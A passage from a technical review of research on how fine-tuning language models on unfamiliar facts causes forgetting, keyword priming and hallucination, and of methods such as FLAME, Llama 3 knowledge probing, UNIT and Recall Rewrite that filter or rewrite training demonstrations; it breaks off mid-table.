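Kaplan and colleagues find the habit explanation hard to reconcile with their results. The random identifiers and the name-like places came with the same questions and the same kind of answers, so if that explanation were right, both should have taught the model to guess. This is a good argument against a guessing habit that applies equally to every question.

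This argument is weaker against the possibility that the model learns to guess based on what a subject's name looks like. A model trained on random identifiers could learn to guess only about those and still answer questions about Milan from its stored knowledge. A model trained on invented names like Bergadena cannot easily tell them from real place names, so it might start guessing about both. The intermediate names also fit this explanation, because a name with more random pieces is easier to tell from a real one.

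The held-out questions also include none that the model could never answer, though the habit account is mainly about such questions. A direct comparison would give the fine-tuned models a way to abstain, ask them about more invented places, and count how often they named a country. The experiments with invented places did not measure this.

The SliCK study's results on relations absent from the training data are also inconclusive, because interference could reduce accuracy on those relations too if their subjects or question wording overlap with the training data.

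The two explanations are compatible, since the same training step could make a model more likely to name a country for any unfamiliar place and also push its answer for Milan towards Greece. Interference is the better-supported explanation for the loss of well-known facts, because it predicted which invented names would do the most damage. The experiments with invented places provide little evidence either way about questions the model could never answer.

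### Erased or only hidden

A model that puts Milan in Greece may still store the right answer, since models often store facts they fail to produce. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some of the loss may be a failure of recall.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a model on 100,000 biographies of invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new invented people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then took copies of the model from different points in this training, briefly retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for the copy taken after 150 steps and 96% for the one from the end of training. The retraining did not include the answers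 to the test questions, so nearly all of those facts must still have been stored in the model.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply its stored knowledge to a task. This conclusion is puzzling because the old and new questions had the same form. Palit and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They pre-trained a small model on two groups of invented people with separate sets of possible answers, so that no hometown or employer appeared in both groups. Then they trained it on 500 new people.

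When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall of the old facts declined slowly, to 94% after 1,000 steps. When the answers came only from group B's set, recall of the facts about group A fell to 53% within 30 steps, climbed back to 93%, and then declined slowly to 75%. This training included no facts about group A, so the recovery cannot have come from relearning them.

According to Palit and colleagues, the sudden fall happens because questions about the same attribute have similar keys. At first, all the new examples push the model towards the same set of answers, and because the keys have a part in common, this push also affects every old fact. Normalisation, which rescales each representation to a fixed length, makes the effect worse. For example, suppose a representation starts as a part of length 3 that identifies the fact. If training adds a shared part of length 4 at right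 angles to it, the total length becomes 5, and rescaling the whole to a length of 3 shrinks the identifying part to 1.8.

Once the model has learned enough about individual new people, the shared part of the change starts to interfere with their facts too. Training then reduces it, and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline in recall. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the scores for each attribute, recall at its lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

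They also tried to undo the damage in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, using 422 real facts of which it recalled 87% before fine-tuning. They trained it either on invented people, whose names gave no clue to the answers, or on real products and their manufacturers. From the total change in each weight matrix they then removed the single largest component, which typically held about 15% of the change by squared size:

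| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. After 400 steps, removing the targeted component lowered recall of the new facts from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products. This was still better than stopping training earlier. When ordinary training on the products had reached 66% on the new facts, the model recalled 72% of the old ones, compared with 79% after the removal.

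When the new facts were about the invented people, the model recovered some old facts during training without any intervention. When they were about the products, its recall of old facts kept falling even after it had learned every new one. Palit and colleagues suggest this happened because the kind of product hints at its manufacturer, so the shared push remains useful and training never reverses it. Most real training data probably contain such hints, so developers should not count on lost facts returning by themselves. But the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pre-trained language model.

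Ye and colleagues provide further evidence that some of the damage is reversible. They found that up to 90% of the parameter changes made during SFT did not improve a model's knowledge, and that undoing them could improve its closed-book answers, depending on the training data.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the facts lost in the Bergadena experiment. The answers for new and old places in that experiment mostly came from the same set of countries, and under that condition Palit and colleagues saw slow decline rather than sudden collapse. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the representations of real places had moved relative to one another, which looks more like damage to individual facts than a shift common to all of them. They did not test whether brief retraining would restore the lost facts.

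## How a new fact spreads into unrelated answers

A new fact can also cause errors by appearing in answers where it does not belong, even if the model has forgotten nothing. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a Google model on one odd text about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water, writing that such water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

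Sun and colleagues call this effect priming, a term from psychology for how one experience influences the response to a related one soon afterwards. In a language model, priming means that training on a text makes the text's keyword more likely in contexts where it does not belong.

### Measuring priming

Sun and colleagues use two scores, both of which divide a probability after training on the text by the same probability before it:

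memorisation score = P_after(keyword | the text leading up to it) ÷ P_before(keyword | the text leading up to it)

priming score = average over test prompts of [ P_after(keyword | prompt) ÷ P_before(keyword | prompt) ]

A score of 1 means no change. If training raises the probability of "vermilion" at the end of the hurricane text from 0.0001 to 0.8, the memorisation score is 8,000. Suppose the probability also rises from 0.00001 to 0.002 in a prompt about sand, from 0.00002 to 0.001 in one about water, and from 0.00001 to 0.0005 in one about skin. The three ratios are 200, 50 and 50, so the priming score is their average, 100.

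Errors can be rare even when the priming score is high. In this example, the model would still describe sand as vermilion only once in 500 attempts. Sun and colleagues therefore also had a model write short continuations and counted how often the keyword appeared. It appeared more often when the priming score was higher.

### The Outlandish dataset

To find out which texts cause priming, Sun and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write most of a dataset of 1,320 short texts, called Outlandish. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, which belong to four themes:

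| Theme | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Colours | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories ranging from true facts to randomly ordered words. One true text ends with the statement that most states require teachers to have a bachelor's degree. A false one describes a compass needle that points toward the nearest haggis.

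Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each text. They trained a model on ordinary material, either demonstrations or Wikipedia articles, in batches of eight examples. For 20 to 40 batches in a row, they replaced one of the eight examples with the Outlandish text. They then tested the model on the text itself and on prompts with the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The model showed some priming on prompts about other themes, but much less.

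### Surprising texts spread more

Sun and colleagues measured eight properties before training, including a text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. Of these, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original place. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and PaLM 2, including two sizes of PaLM 2 and a version of it that had already been fine-tuned.

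Rare words alone do not explain this pattern, because it also held among texts with the same keyword, which shared the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities. This comparison matters because a word like "vermilion" has a low probability almost everywhere, which leaves more room for a large ratio.

The result suggests that unfamiliar facts are especially likely to spread, since a model usually gives a low probability to an answer it has not learned. For many ordinary facts, such as the home village of an obscure painter, that probability would probably be below 1 in 1,000. However, a keyword can also have a low probability because the text contradicts something the model has learned or makes no sense. Outlandish contains texts of all these kinds, so it does not isolate the effect of missing knowledge.

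Priming needs little repetition. When Sun and colleagues included the text in only one of every 20 training batches, the link between surprise and priming was already clear after three appearances. The link was much weaker when they put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

The link may arise because a surprising keyword adds more to the loss, so learning it requires a larger change to the model. If so, priming should grow as the model memorises the text. Priming and memorisation rose together over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. Sun and colleagues say the mechanism remains unknown.

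### Two ways to limit priming

Stepping-stone rewriting makes the keyword less surprising by leading up to it. One Outlandish text claims that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version describes the banana as "a bright red-orange color" before naming the colour, which makes the keyword much more probable when it appears. Sun and colleagues rewrote the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all.

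Sun and colleagues' other method discards the largest changes to the model's parameters. It began as a test of which changes matter. When they kept only the largest 15% of changes, the model still memorised the text and still showed priming. When they kept only the next-largest 15%, priming fell. They then tried undoing only the largest 8%, after undoing 4% had reduced priming only mildly.

| Method | Reduction in priming, PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
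|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Discarding the largest 8% of changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

These are typical reductions in the priming score. A halved score can still be high, since a text whose score fell from 100 to 50 would make the keyword 50 times as likely in the test prompts as before training.

Both methods left memorisation largely intact, and discarding parameter changes did not make PaLM 2 worse at predicting Wikipedia text. The methods therefore seem to do little harm to learning, but the memorisation score measures only whether the model can complete the original text, not whether it can use the fact to answer a question. Palit and colleagues removed a different part of the parameter changes to recover old facts and found a substantial loss of new ones. Stepping-stone rewriting also requires a second model to write the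 new versions.

The success of the rewriting supports the view that surprise causes priming. Rewording and rearranging the texts, or adding texts about what would follow if the claims were true, reduced priming less than the rewriting did. But the priming score measures only the keyword. After training on the rewritten banana text, a model might start to describe sand as "red-orange" instead, and the score would not reflect this. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related words.

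### Priming without forgetting

Suppose a model completes a prompt about the colour of polluted water with "brown" 60% of the time and "vermilion" 0.001% of the time. After training on the hurricane text, those figures become 57% and 5%. The priming score for this prompt is 5,000, yet "brown" is still by far the most likely answer. A test that counts correct answers, like the one Kaplan and colleagues use to measure forgetting, would probably show no change.

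With more training, "vermilion" might become more likely than "brown", and the same test would then show a lost answer. In some of Sun and colleagues' experiments, the keyword did replace an answer the model had been confident about. Even then, the original fact may still be in the parameters, as with the generic answers that Ghosal and colleagues describe.

Forgetting can also occur without priming. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places, how much the model forgot hardly depended on which answers it had learned. Interference between similar names therefore explains the forgetting better than the learned answers showing up in response to other questions.

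### Answers borrowed from other demonstrations

Words from the training data also turn up in unrelated answers after ordinary fine-tuning. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 demonstrations written by people. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the model answered "the Cheshire Cat", and it gave the same answer to two rewordings of the question. One demonstration listed the Cheshire Cat among famous cartoon cats.

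Another fine-tuned model gave the longest word in English as "Hooptown U.S.A.", a nickname for the city of Spokane. The likely source was a demonstration about Spokane, which mentions that the city hosts the world's largest basketball tournament. The base model assigned a probability of 61.6% to the token "p", which begins the name of a lung disease often cited as the longest word, and 12.1% to "H". After fine-tuning, "H" rose to 49.2% and "p" fell to 38%, so the better answer was still likely but no longer ranked first.

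To measure how common this borrowing is, Ghosh and colleagues asked four experts to mark phrases that were false or did not help to answer the question. About 72% of these phrases also occurred in the fine-tuning data. The experts then looked for fine-tuning examples about similar concepts that the phrases might have come from. They found a likely source for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models, but for only 13.9% of 500 phrases from models trained with LoRA, which adjusts far fewer parameters.

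The 72% figure is hard to interpret because many short phrases would occur somewhere in thousands of demonstrations by chance. Experts looking for a related demonstration may also find one too easily. The low figure for LoRA suggests that such coincidences explain only a small part of the 87%, if the experts applied the same standard to both kinds of model. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the source of a false phrase is hard to identify. When they reworded questions to remove the concept shared with the suspected source, only some of the answers improved.

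Ren and Sutherland offer a possible explanation in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Training on one example also changes a model's predictions for others, and these changes accumulate. The model may therefore use a phrase or fact from the answer to one question when it answers another.

A model can also borrow details from its training data because it copies the length of the demonstrations. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model on LIMA, a set of 1,000 mostly long and detailed answers, and found that it sometimes began correctly and then added false details, some of them from the training data. They had GPT-4 shorten the demonstrations and trained a second model on the shortened versions. In 32.5% of comparisons, the first model added false facts to prolong its answer and the second did not. In a further 18%, only the first model got the central facts wrong. However, the comparison's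 five categories did not include one for cases where only the second model made an error.

### From one text to a whole training set

In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the new text usually made up an eighth of the training data while it was present. Even in the most widely spaced version, it appeared once in every 400 examples. In a dataset like Dolly, each demonstration appears once in 15,000 examples, so a single surprising demonstration may have much less effect unless others reinforce it.

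Sun and colleagues also trained models on two texts at once, always with different themes, and each text caused as much priming as it did alone. This does not show what happens with thousands of texts. If demonstrations name many different colours, their effects might cancel out, but a colour that appears in hundreds of them might spread further than it would from any single text.

The experiments also don't show what makes a prompt vulnerable to priming. The hurricane text shares both a theme and the word "color" with the prompts about sand and water, but neither with the prompts about jobs or places. Dang and colleagues found that damage from unfamiliar facts depends more on shared wording than on shared meaning, and the same may be true of priming.

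Pletenev and colleagues provide some evidence on larger training sets, each containing one familiar fact for every new one. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ten new facts, the number of different answers it gave to their test questions fell by more than half. One answer, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times in about 210,000 responses. They then examined questions that the model always answered correctly before training and never afterwards. The table shows how often its answer after training was one that it had started to overuse, or one from the new facts.

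| New facts | Known facts lost | Replaced by an overused answer | Replaced by an answer from the new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 709 | 25% | 10% |
| 50 | 275 | 3% | 0% |
| 100 | 425 | 0% | 8% |
| 500 | 802 | 1% | 23% |

The overuse of single answers nearly disappeared in the larger sets. In the largest set, answers from the new facts replaced almost a quarter of the lost facts, but some of these matches may be coincidences, because 500 facts will include common answers such as London. Other answers replaced the rest of the lost facts, so the intrusion of trained answers explains at most part of the damage.

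Training on many false answers may have a broader effect than the spread of particular words. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) examines a method that makes a model unlearn a topic by training it on false answers about that topic. The trained models also gave more false answers to unrelated questions, which the paper attributes to a lasting tendency to fabricate. This resembles the general habit of guessing that Schulman and Goldberg feared. But the unlearning method uses deliberately false demonstrations, while most unfamiliar demonstrations are true, so their effects may differ.

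## Using the model's own answers as demonstrations

If a base model writes its own demonstrations, they should contain only facts it already has, because no outside writer adds others. A developer can show the model a few questions with good answers, have it answer the other training questions in the same style, and fine-tune it on the results. The model still learns how an assistant answers.

In the earlier example, the model gives the singer's birth year as 1948, 1951 or 1953, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the true year is 1953. Repeated training on a human demonstration that gives 1953 pushes that year's probability from 0.2 towards 1. Ten answers sampled from the model would on average give 1948 five times, 1951 three times and 1953 twice. Training on these answers barely changes the model's probabilities, because the shares already match them. (Developers often sample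 at a temperature of about 0.7, which changes the shares to about 57%, 28% and 15%, so training makes the model somewhat more certain.) However, all ten answers state a year without hedging, and on average eight are wrong. Training on its own answers doesn't make the model memorise an unfamiliar fact, but it still trains it to guess. Kaplan and colleagues pursue a similar aim with self-distillation, which leaves the demonstrations unchanged.

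Becker and colleagues point out that a model's own answers can fail in two ways. The model may invent claims as it writes, so its answer goes beyond what it knows. It may also hold false beliefs, so even a claim it recalls every time can be wrong.

### Inventions and false beliefs

Reinforcement learning experiments provide evidence that models learn false statements that they generate themselves. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions with a reward that depended only on the final answer. A model could earn the full reward for naming Mount Everest even if its reasoning had placed the mountain in Arizona. The researchers turned such false statements into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often the model chose the false option later in training. This rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage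 points for statements in rewarded responses, compared with 0.17 points for statements the model had made about questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same when the model had retracted the false statement within the same response.

SFT on a model's own answers also makes every token of those answers more likely, so it could have a similar effect. But RL rewards some responses more than others, while unfiltered SFT trains on all of them, and different made-up claims about the same subject may partly cancel out. The RL result is more relevant to developers who keep only responses with a correct final answer, because any false statements in those responses stay in the training data.

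False beliefs are harder to remove because the model's answers show no sign of doubt. Qwen3-4B-Base, which always put dark matter at 27%, would probably repeat that figure in its own demonstration. Training on that demonstration would preserve the error without teaching the model anything new. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, this kind of training did less damage than training on correct but unfamiliar answers.

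### FLAME's pilot study

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared self-written demonstrations with more accurate ones. They had the base model Llama 2 7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people, with five sample biographies in the prompt. They produced a second set the same way but added ten retrieved Wikipedia passages to each prompt. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and tested both copies on 183 other people without retrieved passages.

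They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common substitute for RL that trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β × [ log (P(*y*⁺ | *x*) ÷ P₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log (P(*y*⁻ | *x*) ÷ P₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)) ] )

P₀ is the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In one version, both answers came from the base model, and the preferred answer was the one with the higher FActScore. In the other, the preferred answer was a biography written with retrieval, and the rejected answer was one written without it.

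| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with sample biographies | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| The same, with retrieved passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own more accurate biographies preferred | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-assisted biographies preferred | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

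The retrieval-assisted biographies were much more accurate, yet SFT on them produced the less accurate model. The two SFT models differ by only 2.2 points, which is weak evidence with a sample of 183 people, but the difference after DPO is far larger. The model trained to prefer retrieval-assisted biographies made about 48 claims per biography, although the retrieval-assisted ones averaged only about 35. It had apparently learned to sound well informed without having the facts. DPO can also exaggerate any difference in style between the two sets of biographies, so unfamiliar facts may not be the only cause.

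SFT on the model's own answers left it slightly less accurate than the base model given sample biographies. Only the version that selected the more accurate answers did better.

### From biographies to a general assistant

An assistant also has to write stories and give advice, for which human demonstrations may be better than a base model's attempts. Lin and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers only for prompts that ask for facts. Their full method, FLAME (short for factuality-aware alignment), starts from Llama 2 70B and 3,200 prompts with human answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of crowd-written conversations. The SFT stage has four steps:

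1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the human answers, and ask it whether each prompt needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It classed 1,013 prompts as fact-seeking, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and 2,187 as other, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon.
2. For each fact-seeking prompt, find the five most similar prompts in the collection and show them to the base model with their human answers.
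3. Sample ten answers from the base model.
4. Fine-tune the base model on these answers for the fact-seeking prompts and on the human answers for the rest.

When Lin and colleagues skipped the sorting and mixed human answers with the model's own for every prompt, the model followed instructions less well and its biographies were slightly less accurate.

For the preference stage, they generated another 20,000 prompts and had the fine-tuned model write four answers to each. The same model then rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer followed the instructions, and the best and worst answers formed an instruction pair. For fact-seeking prompts, a second scorer split the answers into claims and checked each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct claims also formed a factuality pair, unless their instruction ratings differed by more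 than half a point. This produced 18,603 instruction pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs, and training drew equally from both kinds.

The factuality scorer was rather inaccurate. Its ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with a ranking based on human annotations (on Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Lin and colleagues tested each stage separately. The win rate in the table is the share of 805 varied prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answer to the standard pipeline's. The standard pipeline used human answers and instruction pairs. The last three columns are FActScores on biographies, on 241 fact-seeking prompts from the 805 (Alpaca Fact), and on 141 other knowledge-heavy prompts (FAVA).

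| SFT answers to fact-seeking prompts | Preference pairs | Win rate | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Model's own | None | 29.1% | 49.5% | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Human | Instruction | 50.0% | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Model's own | Instruction | 50.4% | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
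| Model's own (full FLAME) | Both | 51.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

With the preference pairs held constant, self-written answers raised the biography score by 3.0 to 4.8 points with almost no loss in win rate. Adding factuality pairs raised it by another 1.6 to 2.6 points and made a larger difference on Alpaca Fact. Full FLAME made 28.5 wrong claims per biography, compared with 35.0 for the standard pipeline, and slightly more correct ones. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME wrote a shorter one.

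The base model scored 53.1% with five sample biographies in its prompt, higher than any fine-tuned version. FLAME therefore limited the loss of accuracy from fine-tuning but did not eliminate it. The comparison also doesn't isolate unfamiliar facts as the cause, because fact-seeking prompts had ten self-written answers each but only one human answer, and the model made about 39 claims per biography instead of 48 after SFT on the self-written answers.

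*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports an independent attempt to rebuild FLAME at 70 billion parameters, which found smaller gains. The full method scored 2.6 points above the standard pipeline on biographies, compared with the 5.6 points that Lin and colleagues reported. Self-written answers alone added only 0.7 points after SFT. The win rate was 37.7% instead of 51.2%, which contradicts the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. But the original scorers were unavailable and the original judge had been retired, so the replacements may explain part of the gap. Becker and colleagues found no gain from FLAME's SFT stage in a much smaller model.

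### Llama 3's knowledge probing

Meta used self-written answers to decide when its Llama 3 models should refuse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adopts the principle that later training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
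4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as a reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as training data.

Suppose a passage says that the painter Ada Lindqvist was born in Gothenburg. If the model keeps answering Stockholm or Malmö, it is making specific claims without the knowledge to support them, so it is trained to refuse the question. If it answers only that she came from Europe, it has not given a false detail, so there is less reason to train it to refuse.

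Meta's method resembles the relabelling of unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't need a dataset of questions with known answers. Meta can generate questions from passages in the pre-training text, on any topic the text covers, and check the model's answers against those passages. A wrong answer also shows that the model cannot reliably recall something it has probably read.

The passage can contain a common misconception. If the model has also learned it, the judge will accept the false answer. Meta therefore added a limited amount of human-labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. The Llama 3 report does not compare models trained with and without the probing data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

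False beliefs may also be harder to correct through refusal training than guesses are. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers based on what a model has learned about a subject, such as giving a singer's birthplace as the city where she built her career, from guesses that have no such basis. After training on refusals for 1,000 guesses, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions that led to guesses, but only 28% of those that led to errors based on learned associations. Training directly on errors of that kind raised the 28% only to 33%. A refusal step like Meta's might therefore generalise well to subjects the model knows nothing about but poorly to misconceptions.

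### Separating authorship from accuracy

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of who wrote the demonstrations. It covers three instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters and three tasks: biographies, plots of books and films, and definitions of medical terms. It compares demonstrations based on Wikipedia texts with demonstrations based on the model's own answers, minus any claims that Wikipedia did not support. The same language model wrote up both versions of each demonstration from the same number of claims, so length and style should have differed little.

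A further version kept the same number of claims from the model's answers but chose them at random. The table shows the share of supported claims in biographies of new people:

| Training data | Mistral 7B Instruct | Gemma 7B IT | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Own answers, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Own answers, supported claims | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |

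Training on the supported claims from a model's own answers gave better results than training on Wikipedia text in all nine combinations of model and task, by 4 to 33 points. Both kinds of training data were almost entirely accurate, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the models were more familiar with the claims they had written.

The random claims beat Wikipedia text in six of the nine combinations, even though many of them were false. But on medical terms, Wikipedia was better for Mistral (56.8% against 41.1%) and Llama 2 (48.9% against 41.2%). A model's own unchecked answers are therefore not a reliable substitute for accurate ones. Removing claims that a probe of the model's internal activity classified as false worked slightly better than checking claims against Wikipedia, although it left more errors in the training data.

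Unequal training length weakens the comparison. Each subject had ten self-written answers but only one Wikipedia text, so the models were trained on the Wikipedia data for ten times as many steps. In the SliCK study, unfamiliar facts caused most of their harm late in training, so some of the gap may come from repeating the Wikipedia text. All the fine-tuned models also made far fewer claims, with Mistral's biographies falling from about 63 claims to between 10 and 13.

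More recent work uses checked, self-written answers to train models that reason before they answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, had models reason about and answer 5,000 everyday questions, then used web searches to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 rewrote each answer to rely only on the reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. The researchers then trained each model to write the reasoning, the labels and the shortened answer.

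Across five tests, the average of a score that combines accuracy with the number of supported claims rose from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. The labels, the web checks, GPT-5's editing and the use of the models' own text could each have contributed to these gains. Luo and colleagues did not isolate the effect of using the models' own text, which would have required applying the same checks and editing to answers from another source.

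Self-written answers also cannot make up for missing knowledge. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* notes that a model with no knowledge of a field would at best learn to always abstain there. A model that knows less about people from some groups might also learn to refuse more often to write their biographies. Even when a model has the facts, it may not use them all. Becker and colleagues point out that replacing a human answer entirely discards any claims in it that the model could have recalled but did not write.

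## Removing claims that the model cannot recall

A developer can keep a human-written answer and delete only the facts that the base model lacks, though identifying those facts is hard. In the demonstration about dark matter, the developer would cut the figure of 85% and leave the definition, which the model can recall.

### Dropping whole demonstrations

A simpler method is to drop every demonstration that contains too much unfamiliar material. In *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write a reference text for each demonstration that called for factual knowledge, along with three multiple-choice questions about the text. They dropped the demonstration if the base model got too few of the questions right.

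They fine-tuned four base models on the demonstrations that remained from a set of 70,000. GPT-4 then found false statements in fewer of the models' answers in all 16 combinations of model and test set, and the answers were about as helpful as before. But most of the improvements, which ranged from 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points, were small, and two of the four test sets had 100 prompts or fewer. They also didn't compare this method with dropping the same number of demonstrations at random.

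Wan and colleagues also tried changing the unfamiliar answers to refusals, which seemed to work better. On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, the hallucination rate of one model, Pythia 7B, fell from 85% to 60%, but the 60% is based on only about five answers, because the model refused 95% of the questions and they left refusals out of the calculation.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, used a method called NOVA to rank demonstrations by how familiar they are to the base model. The model writes several answers to each prompt. A demonstration counts as familiar if these answers are similar to one another and many of them mean the same as the demonstrated answer. Selecting by familiarity alone reduced hallucination but made the model worse at following instructions, so they added a score for quality.

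A model trained on the 5% of Alpaca's 52,002 demonstrations that NOVA ranked highest had a FActScore of 50.3% on biographies, compared with 42.4% for one trained on the full set. Three other methods, designed to select demonstrations for quality rather than familiarity, reached 47.9–48.2% with the same amount of data. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on a small, well-chosen set, and about 2 points from selecting for familiarity.

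### Cutting claims with a low probability

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* introduced UNIT, which removes single claims. It relies on claim-conditioned probability, which gives every token of a claim a score between 0 and 1. The claim's uncertainty is

1 − (score of token 1 × score of token 2 × …)

Suppose a demonstration says that a singer was born in Leeds in 1948. If the model's score is 0.9 for the city, 0.6 for the year and 1 for everything else, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.46. UNIT removes the most uncertain quarter of the claims in the dataset, and a language model writes a new answer from the demonstration's remaining claims. If none remain, the new answer is an apology.

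This cut-off is relative, so UNIT removes a quarter of the claims whether the model can recall half of them or nearly all. The score also works badly when one claim follows from another. If a solution wrongly states that 2 + 2 is 3 and then adds 1 to get 4, the first step looks uncertain but the second does not, because it is correct given the first. The paper therefore applies UNIT only to prompts that ask for information.

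The paper tested UNIT on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with eight mixtures of human-written demonstrations, using two test sets for each model and mixture. UNIT raised the share of supported claims in all 32 comparisons, by 1 to 21 points. In one case, the share in Llama's biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5%. The models trained for only three epochs, so the unedited demonstrations did harm earlier than the SliCK study would suggest. However, removing claims also makes demonstrations shorter, and models that learn to write less tend to be more accurate, so length may explain part of the gain.

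A GPT-4o judge, told to ignore whether answers were true, rated Llama's answers as less informative with UNIT in every comparison, but rated Qwen's as more informative in 11 of 16.

A second version of UNIT keeps every claim and adds a list of the uncertain ones at the end of the answer. Models trained this way could hardly distinguish their false claims from their true ones. Their balanced accuracy was 49–55%, where chance gives 50%. This measure averages the share of false claims they listed and the share of true claims they left off the list. Even with the best threshold, claim-conditioned probability would have reached at most 66%, so it is a weak guide to whether a claim is true. For choosing which claims to delete, however, it only has to indicate whether the model knows them.

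### Questioning the model about each claim

Becker and colleagues test recall directly. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, has six steps, and GPT-5 mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, carries out all of them except the third and the fifth:

1. Split the demonstrated answer into claims. These include knowledge that the answer relies on without stating it, such as the number of lines in a haiku. Claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, always stay.
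2. Write five questions about each remaining claim. Each question must make sense by itself and must not give away the answer.
3. Have the base model answer each question twice.
4. Judge whether each answer agrees with the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Class the claim as known if at least two questions got an agreeing answer and at most two got a contradicting one.
6. Remove the unknown claims with as few edits as possible. If too little is left to answer the prompt, replace the whole answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

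Becker and colleagues abbreviate the rule in step 5 as 2/1/2/1. The 1s mean that one answer is enough for a question to count as agreeing or contradicting.

Suppose a demonstration claims that the invented painter Ada Lindqvist died in 1931, and the base model answers five questions about the year of her death as follows:

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Any agreeing? | Any contradicting? |
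|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1931 | 1931 | yes | no |
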